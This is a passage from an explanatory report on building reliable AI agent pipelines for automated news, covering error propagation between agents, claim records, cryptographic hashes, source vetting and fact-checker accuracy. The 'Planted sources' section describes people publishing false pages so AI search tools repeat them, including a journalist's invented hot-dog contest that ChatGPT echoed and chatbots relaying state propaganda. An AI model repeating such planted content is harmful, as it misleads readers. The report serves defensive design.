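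The choice of models may also explain part of the improvement. Meta's Llama 3 70B had an average score of 0.272413 across the study, exactly the average for the last agent in the three-agent chains. Llama therefore seems to have always gone last in the main experiment, and it may make fewer unsupported claims than the other models. A separate comparison of model orders suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. Chains ending with OpenAI's GPT-5.3 scored 0.326 and 0.338, still better than the 0.418 that GPT-5.3 averaged when it went first.

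Two design differences probably explain why errors faded in Jamshidi and colleagues' chains but persisted in Singh and Pawar's pipeline. Each agent in the chains received the original question and all earlier answers, so it could compare versions. The models had also learned about the subjects in training, so they could correct some mistakes from memory, which is rarely possible with recent news. Jamshidi and colleagues describe a test with planted errors, which would have made the two studies easier to compare, but they report no results from it.

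### Pipelines with branches

Both studies of individual errors used chains of agents, but in some newsrooms, such as Redazione Zero, agents work side by side. Working side by side protects against some errors much better than others.

In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested six arrangements of agents, including a chain, a parallel vote, a debate and a hierarchy. The agents answered questions that required facts from several Wikipedia articles. When a single agent received false information, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 percentage points on average, depending on the model. When all the agents received the same false information, it fell by 16 to 27 points. The largest of the three models was the most accurate to begin with, but its accuracy still fell by 21 to 33 points when every agent had the false information.

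A vote doesn't solve this. Kurni (2026) points out in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* that a large majority can reflect a single mistake if the agents inherited the same wrong evidence. And when branches have different tasks, there is nothing to vote on. One agent may look up the cost while another looks up the traffic, and the article needs both to be right. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) notes that when agents divide up a task, adding such branches provides no backup for any of them.

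How far an error spreads also depends on which agent makes it. Xie and colleagues gave one agent an outdated notice about a data source and counted how many others came to rely on it. In two systems with a supervising agent, the notice spread to every agent when it was given to the supervisor. When it was given to a worker, it reached 9.7% of the agents in one system and 15.9% in the other. They also gave the notice to the entry agent in six systems, and in five of them it eventually reached every agent, even where some agents had the job of reviewing the others' work. In a newsroom, the equivalent of the supervisor is the agent that compiles the briefing all the others use.

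It therefore makes sense to check most carefully where branches meet. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared ways of organising agents on tasks such as web research, financial analysis and programming. When agents worked independently and their results were combined unchecked, errors were amplified by a factor of 17.2. With a central coordinator that checked results first, the factor was 4.4. Extra agents also tended to make results worse on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time. For a four-sentence story based on one document, the safest design may be a single agent and a gate, because fewer handoffs give errors fewer places to change.

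Checking selectively also uses fewer tokens, the units of text that models process and companies charge for. Xie and colleagues' strictest mode looked up every doubtful claim and kept the planted falsehood out in 94% of runs, using about 57,600 tokens per successful run. Another mode looked up doubtful claims only from agents that combine, summarise or decide. It kept the falsehood out in 93% of runs, using about 30,800 tokens per successful run.

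A newsroom that can afford only a few gates in its pipeline could put one after the agents that read the sources, one where their findings are combined and one before publication. Singh and Pawar would add another wherever agents save facts for later use. If the wrong repair cost gets into a newsroom's permanent file on the Mill Street bridge, the error could turn up in every future article about the bridge.

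### Passing a claim record along with the text

A check late in the pipeline can do little if it receives only prose. One remedy is to include a claim record in every handoff, so that each agent and checker receives the evidence for a claim along with its current wording.

Suppose the writing agent in the bridge story had added that the repairs would cost three and a half times the town's yearly budget for bridges, which is €120,000. The record for the cost might look like this after the gate has done its work:

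| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The repairs will cost €240,000. |
| Source | Town council minutes, item 6 |
| Passage | "Mill Street bridge: closure for repairs from 3 March. Cost: €240,000. Approved 7–4." |
| Read | 9:02, by the monitoring agent |
| Saved copy | Minutes as published at 9:02, with a hash of the file |
| Support | Yes, the passage gives the same amount |
| Last check | 9:06, by the gate after the writing agent, against the saved copy |
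| Changes in wording | Research agent, 9:03: €240,000. Writing agent, 9:05: €420,000. Gate, 9:06: €240,000 |
| Claims that depend on it | "three and a half times the yearly bridge budget" (needs recalculating: now twice) |

The last row deals with the problem in the Boeing example. A gate that corrected only the cost would leave the budget comparison wrong, because the agent had calculated that comparison from €420,000. The record connects the two claims, so the pipeline can recalculate the comparison when the cost changes. The history of changes also shows that the writing agent made the mistake, and if that agent keeps swapping digits, the publisher can replace it.

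The "support" entry has to show more than that a link exists. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace evidence through agent systems, lists five conditions that current systems often confuse: whether there is a citation, whether the source is relevant, whether it supports the claim, whether it contradicts the claim, and whether the agent left out important evidence. The two-year-old article about traffic on the bridge is relevant and has a working link, but it doesn't support a statement about how many vehicles cross today.

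Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested whether such records prevent claims from changing. They took statements that Wikipedia neither confirmed nor contradicted and passed each through five agents, each of which had to write a short summary for the next. When the agents passed on only text, 62.7% of the statements kept their meaning if all five agents used the same model, and 31.3% did if each used a different model. When each agent also received and returned a record of the claim's status, source, evidence and history, the figures rose to 97.0% and 95.7%.

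These effects are large, but they come from an easy version of the task. The agents handled one statement at a time, while a news article may contain dozens, and the models were small. Cao and Dou also changed the format and the information together. Each agent with a record had to return the claim in a separate field, which may have encouraged it to copy the wording instead of rewriting it. They did not test the parts of the record separately, so the source and history may have contributed less than the format.

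Cao and Dou's system also neither verifies claims nor blocks them, so a false statement can reach the last agent unchanged. But its records can keep the label "unsupported" attached to a statement, so that a later gate can act on it. Singh and Pawar mention structured handoffs of this kind as an alternative to their gates but did not test them, so it is unclear how much either method would add to the other.

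Agents can damage the record itself. In the chain of different models, the fourth agent, Mistral 7B, returned a complete and unaltered record in only 64.6% of cases. It is safer to store the record in ordinary software and let agents read it but not rewrite it. *NewsLens* (2026), a system for analysing bias in news articles, works similarly: a fact-checking agent first writes its findings to a shared store, which later agents can read but not change. This prevents a writing agent from altering the facts by mistake, but it also puts the fact-checking agent in the same position as Xie and colleagues' supervisor. If it records €420,000, every later agent will treat that figure as established, so the store needs to let a gate reopen an entry.

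Other designs use separate agents or programs to maintain the evidence and enforce checks. *Data Journalist Agent* (2026) describes a virtual newsroom that turns datasets into articles. Its Inspector links the elements behind the finished article into a traceable chain of evidence. *VReAct* (2026) keeps its checkers outside the agent whose work they judge. The controlling program enforces their verdicts, and after a rejection the agent redoes only the stage that failed. In the bridge story, the agent would rewrite the sentence about the cost without repeating the research.

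### What a cryptographic hash proves

The claim record for the bridge includes a cryptographic hash of the minutes, which is a short string of characters that a program calculates from the file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing even one digit gives a completely different one. With a good hashing method, finding a second file with the same hash is practically impossible. Nobody can recover the text from the hash, so the record also needs a saved copy of the minutes.

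Rusconi, in *AI agents and cryptographic hashes*, describes ProofPress, an Italian AI-native publication and platform where 12 specialised agents monitor about 4,000 sources. A person sets the editorial line and supervises the work. The system compares the agents' text with what ProofPress calls certified sources, produces a reliability report and seals the article with a hash. Readers can look up the sources and how the system checked them. Andrea Cinelli, who brought the technology to Italy, told Rusconi that ProofPress "makes the news true, transparent and fake-proof", and says two major Italian publishers are testing it.

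The hash proves only that the text has not changed since the hash was calculated. If someone alters a quotation in a copy of a ProofPress article, a reader can calculate the copy's hash and see that it doesn't match the original's. But an article that puts the bridge repairs at €420,000, or includes the invented remark attributed to Marta Lind, gets just as valid a hash as an accurate one. Any assurance that the news is true has to come from comparing the article with its sources before it is sealed. Rusconi's account, which relies largely on Cinelli, gives no error rate for that step.

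Whether a hash can prove that a text is unchanged depends on where the hash is kept. A publisher that controls both the article and the only copy of its hash could alter the article and replace the old hash with a new one. Readers need a copy of the hash that the publisher can't change, for example in an independent archive or on a public blockchain.

Hashes are probably more useful for protecting the history of a claim than for certifying an article. *Soei* (2026), a system for monitoring AI agents that write software, keeps a log in which each entry's hash depends on the one before it, so altering one entry invalidates all the later hashes. In a test on a real log of 42,398 events, it detected a change to a single acknowledgement in the middle. If an outsider held a recent hash, a newsroom with such a log could not quietly delete the entry showing that a gate had flagged the repair cost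 and that someone had published it anyway.

*A2A-CaseVerify* (2026) applies linked hashes to agents that belong to different organisations. If a news agency's AI claimed to have sent a repair cost of €240,000 and a newspaper's AI claimed to have received €420,000, the hashes could show which figure was in the message. Someone would still have to read the minutes to settle a disagreement about what the repairs actually cost.

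## Deciding whether a source can be relied on

A claim record can show that a sentence matches its source, but the sentence will still be wrong if the source is. A pipeline needs answers to six questions before it uses a source. Software can answer part of each question by looking things up. The rest takes judgement, and in a newsroom without a human checkpoint, a model has to make it.

| Question | What a program can check | What needs judgement |
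|---|---|---|
| Does the person or organisation exist? | Company and professional registers, the age and owner of a website | Whether someone real has the expertise they claim |
| Is this the original? | Links, credits, publication times, matching text | Which version came first when nobody gives credit |
| Is it current? | Dates of the page and the event, newer versions, deleted pages | Whether the facts have changed since |
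| Could the source know? | Whether the event was over when the source described it | Whether the person was in a position to see or measure it |
| Does it have an interest? | Owners, employers, lists of state-controlled media | Whether the interest affects this particular claim |
| Does a second source rest on the first? | Text overlap, chains of links, shared mistakes | Whether two differently worded reports come from the same person |

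In the bridge story, the council minutes do well on all six. The traffic article is too old to count as current.

### Experts who do not exist

Within a few months in 2026, outlets including *Forbes*, *Vice*, *Glamour* and Tom's Guide quoted Dr Eleni Nicolaou more than 30 times, on subjects from morning sunlight to retirement. She was supposedly an art therapist from Cyprus and the expert in residence at Davincified, which sells paint-by-numbers kits. Waugh (2026), in *Prominent art therapist quoted by Vice, Forbes and others is AI-generated*, found no trace of her practice online. Her Facebook and LinkedIn profiles led back to Davincified, and her photograph and much of her commentary appeared to be AI-generated. Nobody replied when Waugh asked her to verify her identity. Qwoted, which connects journalists with experts, has removed her profile.

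A pipeline that searched established outlets for quotes from Nicolaou would have found plenty, but those quotes aren't evidence that anyone had met her. Better evidence comes from sources the supposed expert doesn't control, such as a professional register or a university's staff list. A program that traced links could also have detected that every profile linked to the same shop.

As with Marta Lind in the bridge story, finding no trace of a person doesn't prove that the person is fake, and Waugh writes only that Press Gazette could not verify that Nicolaou exists. But a pipeline can leave out the quotation without settling the question, and an article about sunlight will lose very little.

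Nicolaou is not an isolated case. In *Faces of fakery*, Waugh and Ponsford (2026) examined 250 articles from five British titles, all quoting experts, and found more experts who were probably fake. They chose titles that had published such experts before, so their sample can't show how common the problem is across the press.

A real person may still lack the relevant expertise. Qwoted's chief executive, Dan Simon, told Waugh that real agencies also promote real experts with fake expertise. The service has banned hundreds of agencies, executives and experts, some of them for commenting on subjects outside their field. Even after a register confirms that an accountant is real, deciding whether she knows about mortgages takes judgement.

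People usually invent experts to get links from reputable news sites, which help the expert's supposed employer appear higher in Google's results. Waugh (2025), in *Journalists are adding extra checks to keep ahead of the fake experts*, describes the case of Barbara Santini, one of Britain's most widely quoted psychologists, who turned out not to exist. Her profiles were connected with a sex toys website and sellers of CBD, a cannabis extract. A publisher could remove much of the reward by quoting experts without linking to the businesses they represent. Software can enforce that rule without judging whether an expert is real.

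### A 1925 earthquake reported as new

Official sources make mistakes too. At 4:49 p.m. on 21 June 2017, the US Geological Survey (USGS), which monitors earthquakes, emailed an alert about a magnitude 6.8 earthquake near Santa Barbara, California. Researchers had been correcting the recorded location of an earthquake that struck there on 29 June 1925. According to USGS's *Errata for Latest Earthquakes*, the agency's notification software misread the date, changed the year to 2025 and sent out the old earthquake as a new one. Quakebot, a *Los Angeles Times* program that copies data from USGS alerts into a template, produced a story about it, and the newspaper tweeted the news. By 4:55 p.m. the newspaper had updated the story to say the report was wrong.

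A person probably approved the story. Columbia Journalism Review (2014) reported that Quakebot prepared each post and its creator, Ken Schwencke, only had to press "publish". After the 2017 mistake, a spokesperson for the newspaper told iMediaEthics that an editor reviews every Quakebot post before publication. That statement describes the usual practice and doesn't confirm that an editor reviewed this story. The newspaper also called its tweet automated. If an editor did review the story, the human checkpoint failed, perhaps because the text matched the alert and the editor checked it against nothing else.

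The earthquake alert was dated eight years in the future. That alone should have stopped the story, because a one-line rule can reject reports of future events. The BBC's *California earthquake alarm sounded* (2017) reports that the date kept most other newsrooms from reacting. The earthquake also never appeared on the USGS website, according to CBS News' *USGS Embarrassed By Fake Quake Report*, so a program could have caught the mistake by comparing the agency's emails with its web pages. The emails carry a warning that no seismologist has reviewed them.

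Nobody was tweeting about the reported earthquake either, though millions of people should have felt it, according to Anchorage Daily News' *A massive earthquake was reported in California on Wednesday by mistake* (2017). An agent can search for witnesses in seconds. Finding none is strong evidence against a major earthquake near a city, but little evidence against a weak tremor out at sea.

The *Sacramento Bee* had similar trouble nine years later, in March 2026, when its earthquake bot reported several tremors that never happened, including one of magnitude 3.7 off the coast of Santa Cruz County. The USGS quickly withdrew the false notices, but the articles stayed online with links to pages that no longer existed, according to SFist's *Sacramento Bee's AI-Generated Earthquake and Wildfire News Needs Some Work* (2026). The newspaper's wildfire bot also reported a fire in Ventura County,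 California, apparently after a system error confused it with one in Valencia County, New Mexico. A program could have caught the false earthquakes by reopening each source page after a few minutes, and perhaps the wildfire error by comparing the fire's coordinates with the county's borders.

These feeds are still among the best sources available, but a pipeline has to judge each message as well as the organisation that sent it. In December 2025, the USGS sent phones an urgent warning of a magnitude 5.9 earthquake in Nevada that had not happened (Graff, 2025, *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent*).

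### Copies, old stories and premature reports

AI search tools often direct a pipeline to a copy of an article. Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They're All Bad at Citing News* (2025) found that the tools cited syndicated and copied versions instead of the originals. A copy may lack a later correction, and the pipeline can wrongly count it as a second source.

Sometimes a claim is attributed to a report that doesn't exist. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test in which Meta's chatbot attributed a claim about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine *Le Point*. The magazine had never reported it. Pro-Russian websites and Russian state media had spread a video that imitated *Le Point*. A pipeline that required a working link to the report on the magazine's own website would not have found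 one.

The date in a search result may show when a site last updated a page rather than when someone wrote the text. Old news can do damage when it looks recent, as in 2008, when a years-old story about United Airlines' bankruptcy resurfaced. It is safer to look for the date of the event in the text and compare it with archived copies of the page.

A new article can also describe something its author could not yet know. Ray's *The AI Slop Loop* describes several AI-generated articles about the "winners and losers" of a March 2026 Google search update that appeared while Google was still rolling it out. None of the articles named a site. Software can compare an article's date with the end of the event it describes, but judging whether a person could know something is harder. A councillor can explain why she voted against closing a bridge, but she may only be guessing why three colleagues voted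 the same way.

### Five articles and one press release

Suppose a research agent is looking up when the Mill Street bridge will reopen. It finds five articles that all give the date as 12 May.

| Article | What tracing it turns up | Where the date comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Regional newspaper, 9:10 | A link to the building contractor's press release | Press release |
| Radio station's website, 9:40 | No link, but eight of its ten sentences match the release | Press release |
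| News agency, 10:15 | The words "the contractor said" | The contractor |
| National news site, 11:00 | The agency's text under a new headline | The contractor, through the agency |
| AI-written local site, 13:30 | New wording and no credit, but the same misspelling, "Mil Street", as in the release | Probably the press release |

To count independent origins, the agent traces each article back through the sources it relied on and counts the distinct sources where the trails end. Here, all five pages have one origin, a contractor with an interest in promising an early finish. The misspelling reveals the last connection, which a comparison of wording would have missed. Two writers working separately are much less likely to make the same unusual mistake than to give the same correct date.

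How confident the agent should be depends heavily on whether its sources are independent. Suppose the agent starts with even odds that 12 May is the right date, and a source is four times as likely to give that date if it is right than if it is wrong. One source raises the odds to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. Five independent sources would raise them to 4⁵, or 1,024 to 1, a probability of more than 99.9%, while five copies of one source would leave the probability at 80%.

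Next, the agent finds a notice from the council's engineer that also gives 12 May. If she worked out the date herself, there are two origins, and the odds rise to 16 to 1, or about 94%. If she took it from the contractor, there is still only one origin. Her notice may not show which she did, so somebody would have to ask her, and agents have trouble getting replies.

The number of sources also depends on the claim. Five reporters at the contractor's press conference are five witnesses to what he said there, but he is the only source for when the bridge will reopen. A story that both of Redazione Zero's gathering agents found in the same article also has only one origin. Automatic measurements can also make one event look like several. In March 2012, one earthquake in Mexico set off three separate false alerts for southern California, according to the USGS.

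Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Asymmetries in Chinese Factual Search and AI Answers*, tested how much taking a majority of search results improves accuracy. They ran 12,165 yes-or-no questions from real Chinese search logs through three search engines. The first result with a definite answer was right more than 88% of the time when the true answer was yes, but only 32 to 45% of the time when it was no, and taking a majority of the first three definite answers made little difference.

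Liu and colleagues didn't trace where the pages got their information, so copying may not be the cause. People may write more pages that affirm a popular belief than pages that deny it. AI models also classified the search results, and in a sample their labels matched human ones only 80% of the time. But the gap between the number of pages that affirm and deny these beliefs is large, and a pipeline that accepts the majority answer would often publish popular misconceptions.

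AI-written pages could make false agreement more common. The consultancy Graphite simulated AI search tools that retrieved pages derived from earlier AI answers and found that the tools became increasingly likely to make the same recommendations. Axios' *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content* (2026) reported the research and notes that Graphite advises companies on becoming more visible in AI search, so Graphite has a commercial interest in the subject.

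### How many sources in AI search are AI-written

In August 2026, *WIRED* reported that AI tools returned AI-written sources 16% of the time. The figure comes from *Synthetic Sources?* by Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), of Northwestern University, and is a share of the pages the tools cited, not of their answers. Allaham and Diakopoulos gave ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions that real people had asked about politics, health and the environment. The answers cited 26,266 different pages. The researchers could extract the text of 19,154 pages and ran it through Pangram, a program that detects AI-generated writing. Pangram classified 3,056 of these pages as AI-generated or likely to be.

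The true share of cited pages written by AI is probably higher. Pangram missed 31% of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-generated, though it made no mistakes on 200 texts by people and 200 that the researchers had generated with AI. If it missed the same proportion of the cited pages, about 23% of them would be AI-written. Checking for disclosure wouldn't have helped, because the researchers inspected 200 of the flagged pages by hand and found no disclosure of AI use on any of them.

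The share of sources that were AI-written varied widely by search tool: 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. These shares are probably a little low as well, because the totals include cited pages that Pangram never tested.

An AI-written page isn't necessarily wrong. FlowingData quotes a study that classified roughly 35% of newly published websites in mid-2025 as AI-generated or AI-assisted. The study found no statistically significant evidence that the growth of AI text had made the web less accurate. It matters more for a pipeline that a model writing about a council meeting did not attend it. Its article must rest on another source, so an agent should use the article to find the original and give it no weight as evidence.

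### Planted sources

Some people publish false pages so that AI tools will repeat them. In early 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain tested how easy this is by publishing an article called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his personal website, which gets little traffic. The article cited a South Dakota contest that he had made up. ChatGPT repeated the claims, as he recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*.

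Chatbots did much better in NPR's test. NPR worked with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, to write 30 questions about 15 false stories that China, Iran and Russia or their allies had spread. Six chatbots with web access debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. The AI summaries at the top of search results did worse, and those from Microsoft's Bing failed more than half the time. NPR counted muddled answers as failures, including ones that repeated the falsehood and added a warning further down.

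The two tests' results probably differ because of what else was online. Reporters and fact-checkers had written about events such as the shelling of a Ukrainian monastery, which Russia blamed on Ukraine, so the chatbots could find pages that contradicted the false version. Nobody had written about hot dog contests for technology journalists. This fits research by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, cited by NPR, which found that AI tools give more inaccurate answers when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

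That is a problem for local news, where there is often only one page to check. A false notice about the Mill Street bridge might go uncontradicted for days. Companies, like governments, plant flattering material, for instance by publishing lists of the best products that rank their own first. One warning sign is a claim that appears only on pages whose owners benefit from it. In NPR's test, one of ChatGPT's answers included a note that the numbers for a petition against Taiwan's president seemed to come from Chinese state media rather than from audited data. A gate could drop numbers flagged in this way.

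### What the defences cost

A pipeline can accept only sources on an approved list, score each source on its past accuracy, or hold a story until a second independent source confirms it. These three defences would have produced different results in the cases above.

| Defence | Invented art therapist | 1925 earthquake | Planted hot dog article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved list | Lets her through if *Forbes* is on it | Lets it through, since the USGS would be on it | Stops it |
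| Reputation score | Probably lets her through | Lets it through | Probably stops it |
| Waiting for an independent origin | Stops her | Stops it | Stops it |

Using an approved list takes no time, but it can exclude a lot of coverage. In Allaham and Diakopoulos's data, the 25 most-cited websites supplied only 2.9% of the AI-written pages, so an agent restricted to those sites would avoid nearly all such pages but lose 76% of the citations. Few of the 25 were news outlets, so a newsroom would need a different list. A longer list excludes less, and Moj Kraj draws on more than 2,000 sources, but someone has to choose the sources and keep the list up to date.

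A reputation score is more flexible, because a small site with a good record can qualify. But a pipeline that requires a high score will miss a new site's scoops until it has checked enough of the site's stories. Scores also go out of date. Global Investigative Journalism Network's *The Rise of AI-Generated 'News' and Fake Journalists* (2026) describes how a company run by three Australian brothers bought dozens of legitimate news publications and published thousands of articles under more than 50 author names, many with invented credentials. The reputations those publications had before the sale didn't show whether the new articles were reliable. A program can check for a change of owner, a sudden jump in output or a set of new bylines, and reset the score when it finds one.

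Waiting for confirmation works best, provided that the pipeline counts the original sources of a claim rather than the pages that repeat it. Otherwise, thirty articles quoting the same art therapist would count as confirmation. Waiting also takes the most time. Seismologists cancelled most of the false earthquakes in the USGS's list within about 15 minutes, so a delay of that length would have kept most of them out of the news. But it would also have erased Quakebot's lead when a real earthquake struck in March 2014. Quakebot's report beat the *Los Angeles Daily News* by three minutes and *LA Weekly* by nine, according to Columbia Journalism Review.

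Waiting for a retraction can also fail. In May 2015, a software fault stopped the USGS's cancellation emails from reaching subscribers, and in 2011 an analyst accidentally deleted a real earthquake, which triggered a false cancellation. After the delay, a pipeline needs to look for confirmation that the earthquake happened, such as a seismologist's review or reports from people who felt the shaking.

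Some true stories have only one original source. A council's minutes may be the only record of a vote on a bridge, and a newspaper that repeats them doesn't independently confirm the vote. A pipeline that required two original sources for every story would drop most routine council news. The pipeline could accept a first-hand official record on its own if the date makes sense and the document is on the council's website, but still require two original sources for claims by people with something to sell.

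## Checking claims against evidence and how accurate automated fact-checkers are

Once a pipeline has sources it can use, a checker has to compare the draft with them. Most automated fact-checkers do this in five steps: they split the text into claims, rewrite each claim to make sense on its own, choose which claims to check, look for evidence, and judge whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or leaves it undecided. A mistake at any step can lead to a wrong verdict, and it's impossible to tell from the verdict alone where the mistake happened.

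### One paragraph, step by step

Suppose the Mill Street bridge has reopened and a writing agent drafts this paragraph:

> The Mill Street bridge reopened on Tuesday, two weeks late. The repairs cost €300,000, 20% more than the council had approved. The town's engineer said it would have become unsafe if the council had postponed the work. Three shops on the street have shut since the bridge closed. Drivers are relieved.

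A checker needs to split this passage into individual claims, not just sentences, because the first two sentences contain two claims each. If it judged the second sentence as a whole, it might find the correct cost in the council's accounts and approve the sentence even though the percentage is wrong.

Splitting a sentence can also change its meaning. A model that breaks the third sentence into short facts may produce "The Mill Street bridge had become unsafe", which drops both the engineer and the condition. If the engineer wrote that the bridge was still safe but would not be by next winter, the checker will find that her report contradicts this claim and wrongly flag an accurate sentence.

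*MERMAID* (Cao, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a fact-checking system that reduces each claim to a subject, a relation and an object. The researchers inspected 200 of these triples by hand and found errors in 1.5% of the subjects, 4% of the relations and 7.3% of the objects. Between 7% and 13% of the triples contained at least one error, depending on how much the errors overlapped. The researchers consider these rates acceptable, but in an article with 20 claims, the system would break down one to three of them incorrectly.

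Next, each claim has to make sense without the text around it. "Tuesday" becomes "Tuesday 26 May", and "two weeks late" becomes "two weeks after 12 May, the date the contractor had announced". The model has to add facts that aren't in the sentence, and it can add the wrong ones. In the sentence about the engineer, for example, "it" could be the bridge or the repairs. If the model guesses wrong, the checker will judge a claim that isn't in the article.

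Choosing which claims to check saves money, but a newsroom may not need the saving. In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had seven models write false or misleading articles, then estimated the cost of checking them with an agent that ran Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and searched the web. Checking an article cost about 18 US cents on average, two-thirds of it for searches, while writing one cost about 1.5 cents. The gap is large for anyone trying to check the whole internet, but Moj Kraj, which drafts about 100 stories a day, would pay about $18 a day.

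Companies that monitor debates and posts continuously have to choose which claims to check, and models are only moderately good at this. In *Calibrating Small Language Models for Claim Check-Worthiness Detection*, Amatya, V and Setty (2026) asked models to pick out the statements in the 2016 US presidential debates that people had marked as worth checking. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had an F1 score of 69% and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of 63%. The instructions told the models to give statistics and claims about society as a whole the highest priority, local claims medium priority and isolated incidents low priority, and to disregard feelings. A local newspaper using these instructions would neglect to check much of what it publishes, probably including a claim like "Drivers are relieved", even if no driver had said so.

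Another way to save money is to search only when the model is unsure. In *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, Wang, Khalid and colleagues (2026) found that this works poorly when models rate their own certainty, because they are overconfident. On a set of scientific claims, the stated confidence of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro differed from its accuracy by an average of 23.5 percentage points. The researchers cut the gap to 12.9 points by measuring how strongly the model favored one verdict and whether its explanations stayed consistent when it had to assume first that the claim was true and then that it was false. But most news is too recent to be in a model's training data, so a news pipeline still has to search for most claims.

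If the pipeline checks every claim in the paragraph, the result might look like this:

| Claim after rewriting | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The Mill Street bridge reopened on Tuesday 26 May. | Council traffic notice | Supported |
| The Mill Street bridge reopened two weeks after 12 May, the date the contractor had announced. | Traffic notice and the contractor's press release | Supported |
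| The repairs to the Mill Street bridge cost €300,000. | Council's list of payments | Supported |
| The repairs to the Mill Street bridge cost 20% more than the council had approved. | Minutes, which give €240,000 | Contradicted (the difference is 25%) |
| The town's engineer said the Mill Street bridge would have become unsafe if the council had postponed the repairs. | Engineer's report | Supported |
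| Three shops on Mill Street have shut since 3 March. | Business register | Supported |
| Drivers are relieved that the Mill Street bridge has reopened. | None | Not enough evidence |

A gate could now change 20% to 25% and delete the last sentence, leaving only true claims. But suppose two of the three shops had announced in January that they were closing. The paragraph would still mislead, because most readers would conclude that the bridge closure drove all three out of business. Every verdict in the table would be correct, since the fault is in what the paragraph leaves out. To catch it, the checker would have to write down what a reader is likely to infer, "The closure of the bridge caused three shops to shut", and check that as well.

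### From FEVER to SAFE

The procedure grew out of research that checked claims against Wikipedia. In 2018, James Thorne and colleagues released FEVER, a collection of 185,445 claims that people had written by altering sentences from Wikipedia. A system had to find the relevant sentences and label each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. These claims were already short and separate. In 2023, Sewon Min and colleagues introduced FActScore, which added the splitting step. It breaks a model's biography of a person into short facts and reports the share that Wikipedia supports. In 2024, Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented SAFE, which also rewrites each fact to stand alone and checks it using Google Search instead of Wikipedia.

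Wei and colleagues compared SAFE with crowdsourced human raters on about 16,000 facts from the FActScore biographies. SAFE and the raters agreed 72% of the time. The researchers examined 100 of the disagreements and decided that SAFE was right in 76 of them and the raters in 19. If SAFE was also right every time it agreed with the raters, its accuracy was about 93% (0.72 + 0.28 × 0.76). The real figure is probably lower, because SAFE and a rater can make the same mistake. The comparison doesn't show that SAFE matches a professional fact-checker, because the raters were not professionals and worked from Wikipedia, while SAFE could search the web.

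SAFE's results also vary with the claims it checks. When Cao and colleagues reran it with GPT-4o on three collections of model-written answers, its F1 score was 84 to 88% for true claims and 63 to 65% for false ones. Wang and colleagues tested SAFE with GPT-4o on HoVer, a collection of claims that each take several Wikipedia articles to check, and its F1 score was 44% for true claims and 68% for false ones.

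### Finding evidence and using it

A checker can fail because it doesn't find the evidence or because it misjudges what it finds. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) separated these two kinds of error in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* They tested a small open model, the 9-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, on 293 claims. The claims came from FEVER, a sequel to it with deliberately tricky claims, and AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims that professional fact-checkers had investigated. The model first searched small stores that held only evidence chosen by the collections' annotators. It then searched all of Wikipedia for the claims from FEVER and its sequel, and an archive of web pages for each AVeriTeC claim.

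| Claims | Correct with the small stores | Correct with the full collections |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 81.0% | 62.0% |
| FEVER 2.0 | 74.2% | 57.0% |
| AVeriTeC | 65.0% | 36.0% |

Even the 65% score is lower than the 66% a program would have scored by always answering "refuted", because 66 of the 100 AVeriTeC claims were false.

With the small stores, the model received the complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any, but it gave the wrong verdict on 56 of them. One claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The model found the right sentence and correctly reasoned that it refuted the claim, but then entered "supported" as its verdict. A program that compared the verdict with the model's reading of the passage detected the mismatch and changed the verdict to "not enough information", which was also wrong. Eight of ten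 open models tested on identical evidence made this kind of mistake. In 19 of the 27 cases, the models' reading of the passages pointed to the right answer, so a gate that detects such a mismatch should probably request a new verdict before defaulting to "not enough information".

When the model had to search all of Wikipedia, nearly all the additional errors involved claims that lacked enough evidence. It labelled 49 of these 65 claims correctly with the small stores, but only 14 with the full encyclopedia. The small stores often contained nothing about the subject, which made the right answer easy. Wikipedia has related pages on almost everything, and the model treated related material as proof, though some of it may have been proof that the annotators had missed. A news checker could make the same mistake with the two-year-old article about traffic on the bridge.

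Searching more didn't clearly help. An agent that chose its own searches made 8 to 11 model calls per claim, while the basic version made about one. The agent scored 4 points higher on FEVER and 6 points higher on AVeriTeC, but 5 points lower on FEVER 2.0. Chance could explain differences of that size. When Pavlíček and colleagues reran the basic version, 32 of the 293 verdicts changed, even though the model received identical requests for all but one claim.

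The amount of text around the evidence also affects accuracy. In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) gave five open models the right evidence but placed it at various points in up to 16,384 tokens of unrelated text. Accuracy tended to fall as the text grew longer, and was generally higher with the evidence at the beginning or end than in the middle. On claims from FEVEROUS, another collection based on Wikipedia, Qwen 2.5 7B was right 82% of the time when given only the claim and the evidence, and 62% of the time with no evidence. With the evidence in the middle of the unrelated text, it was right 52 to 63% of the time, depending on the length. The larger Qwen3 32B did much better, at 76 to 83%. A pipeline that keeps claim records can avoid most of this problem by giving the checker the relevant passage instead of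 the whole document.

### The annual competitions

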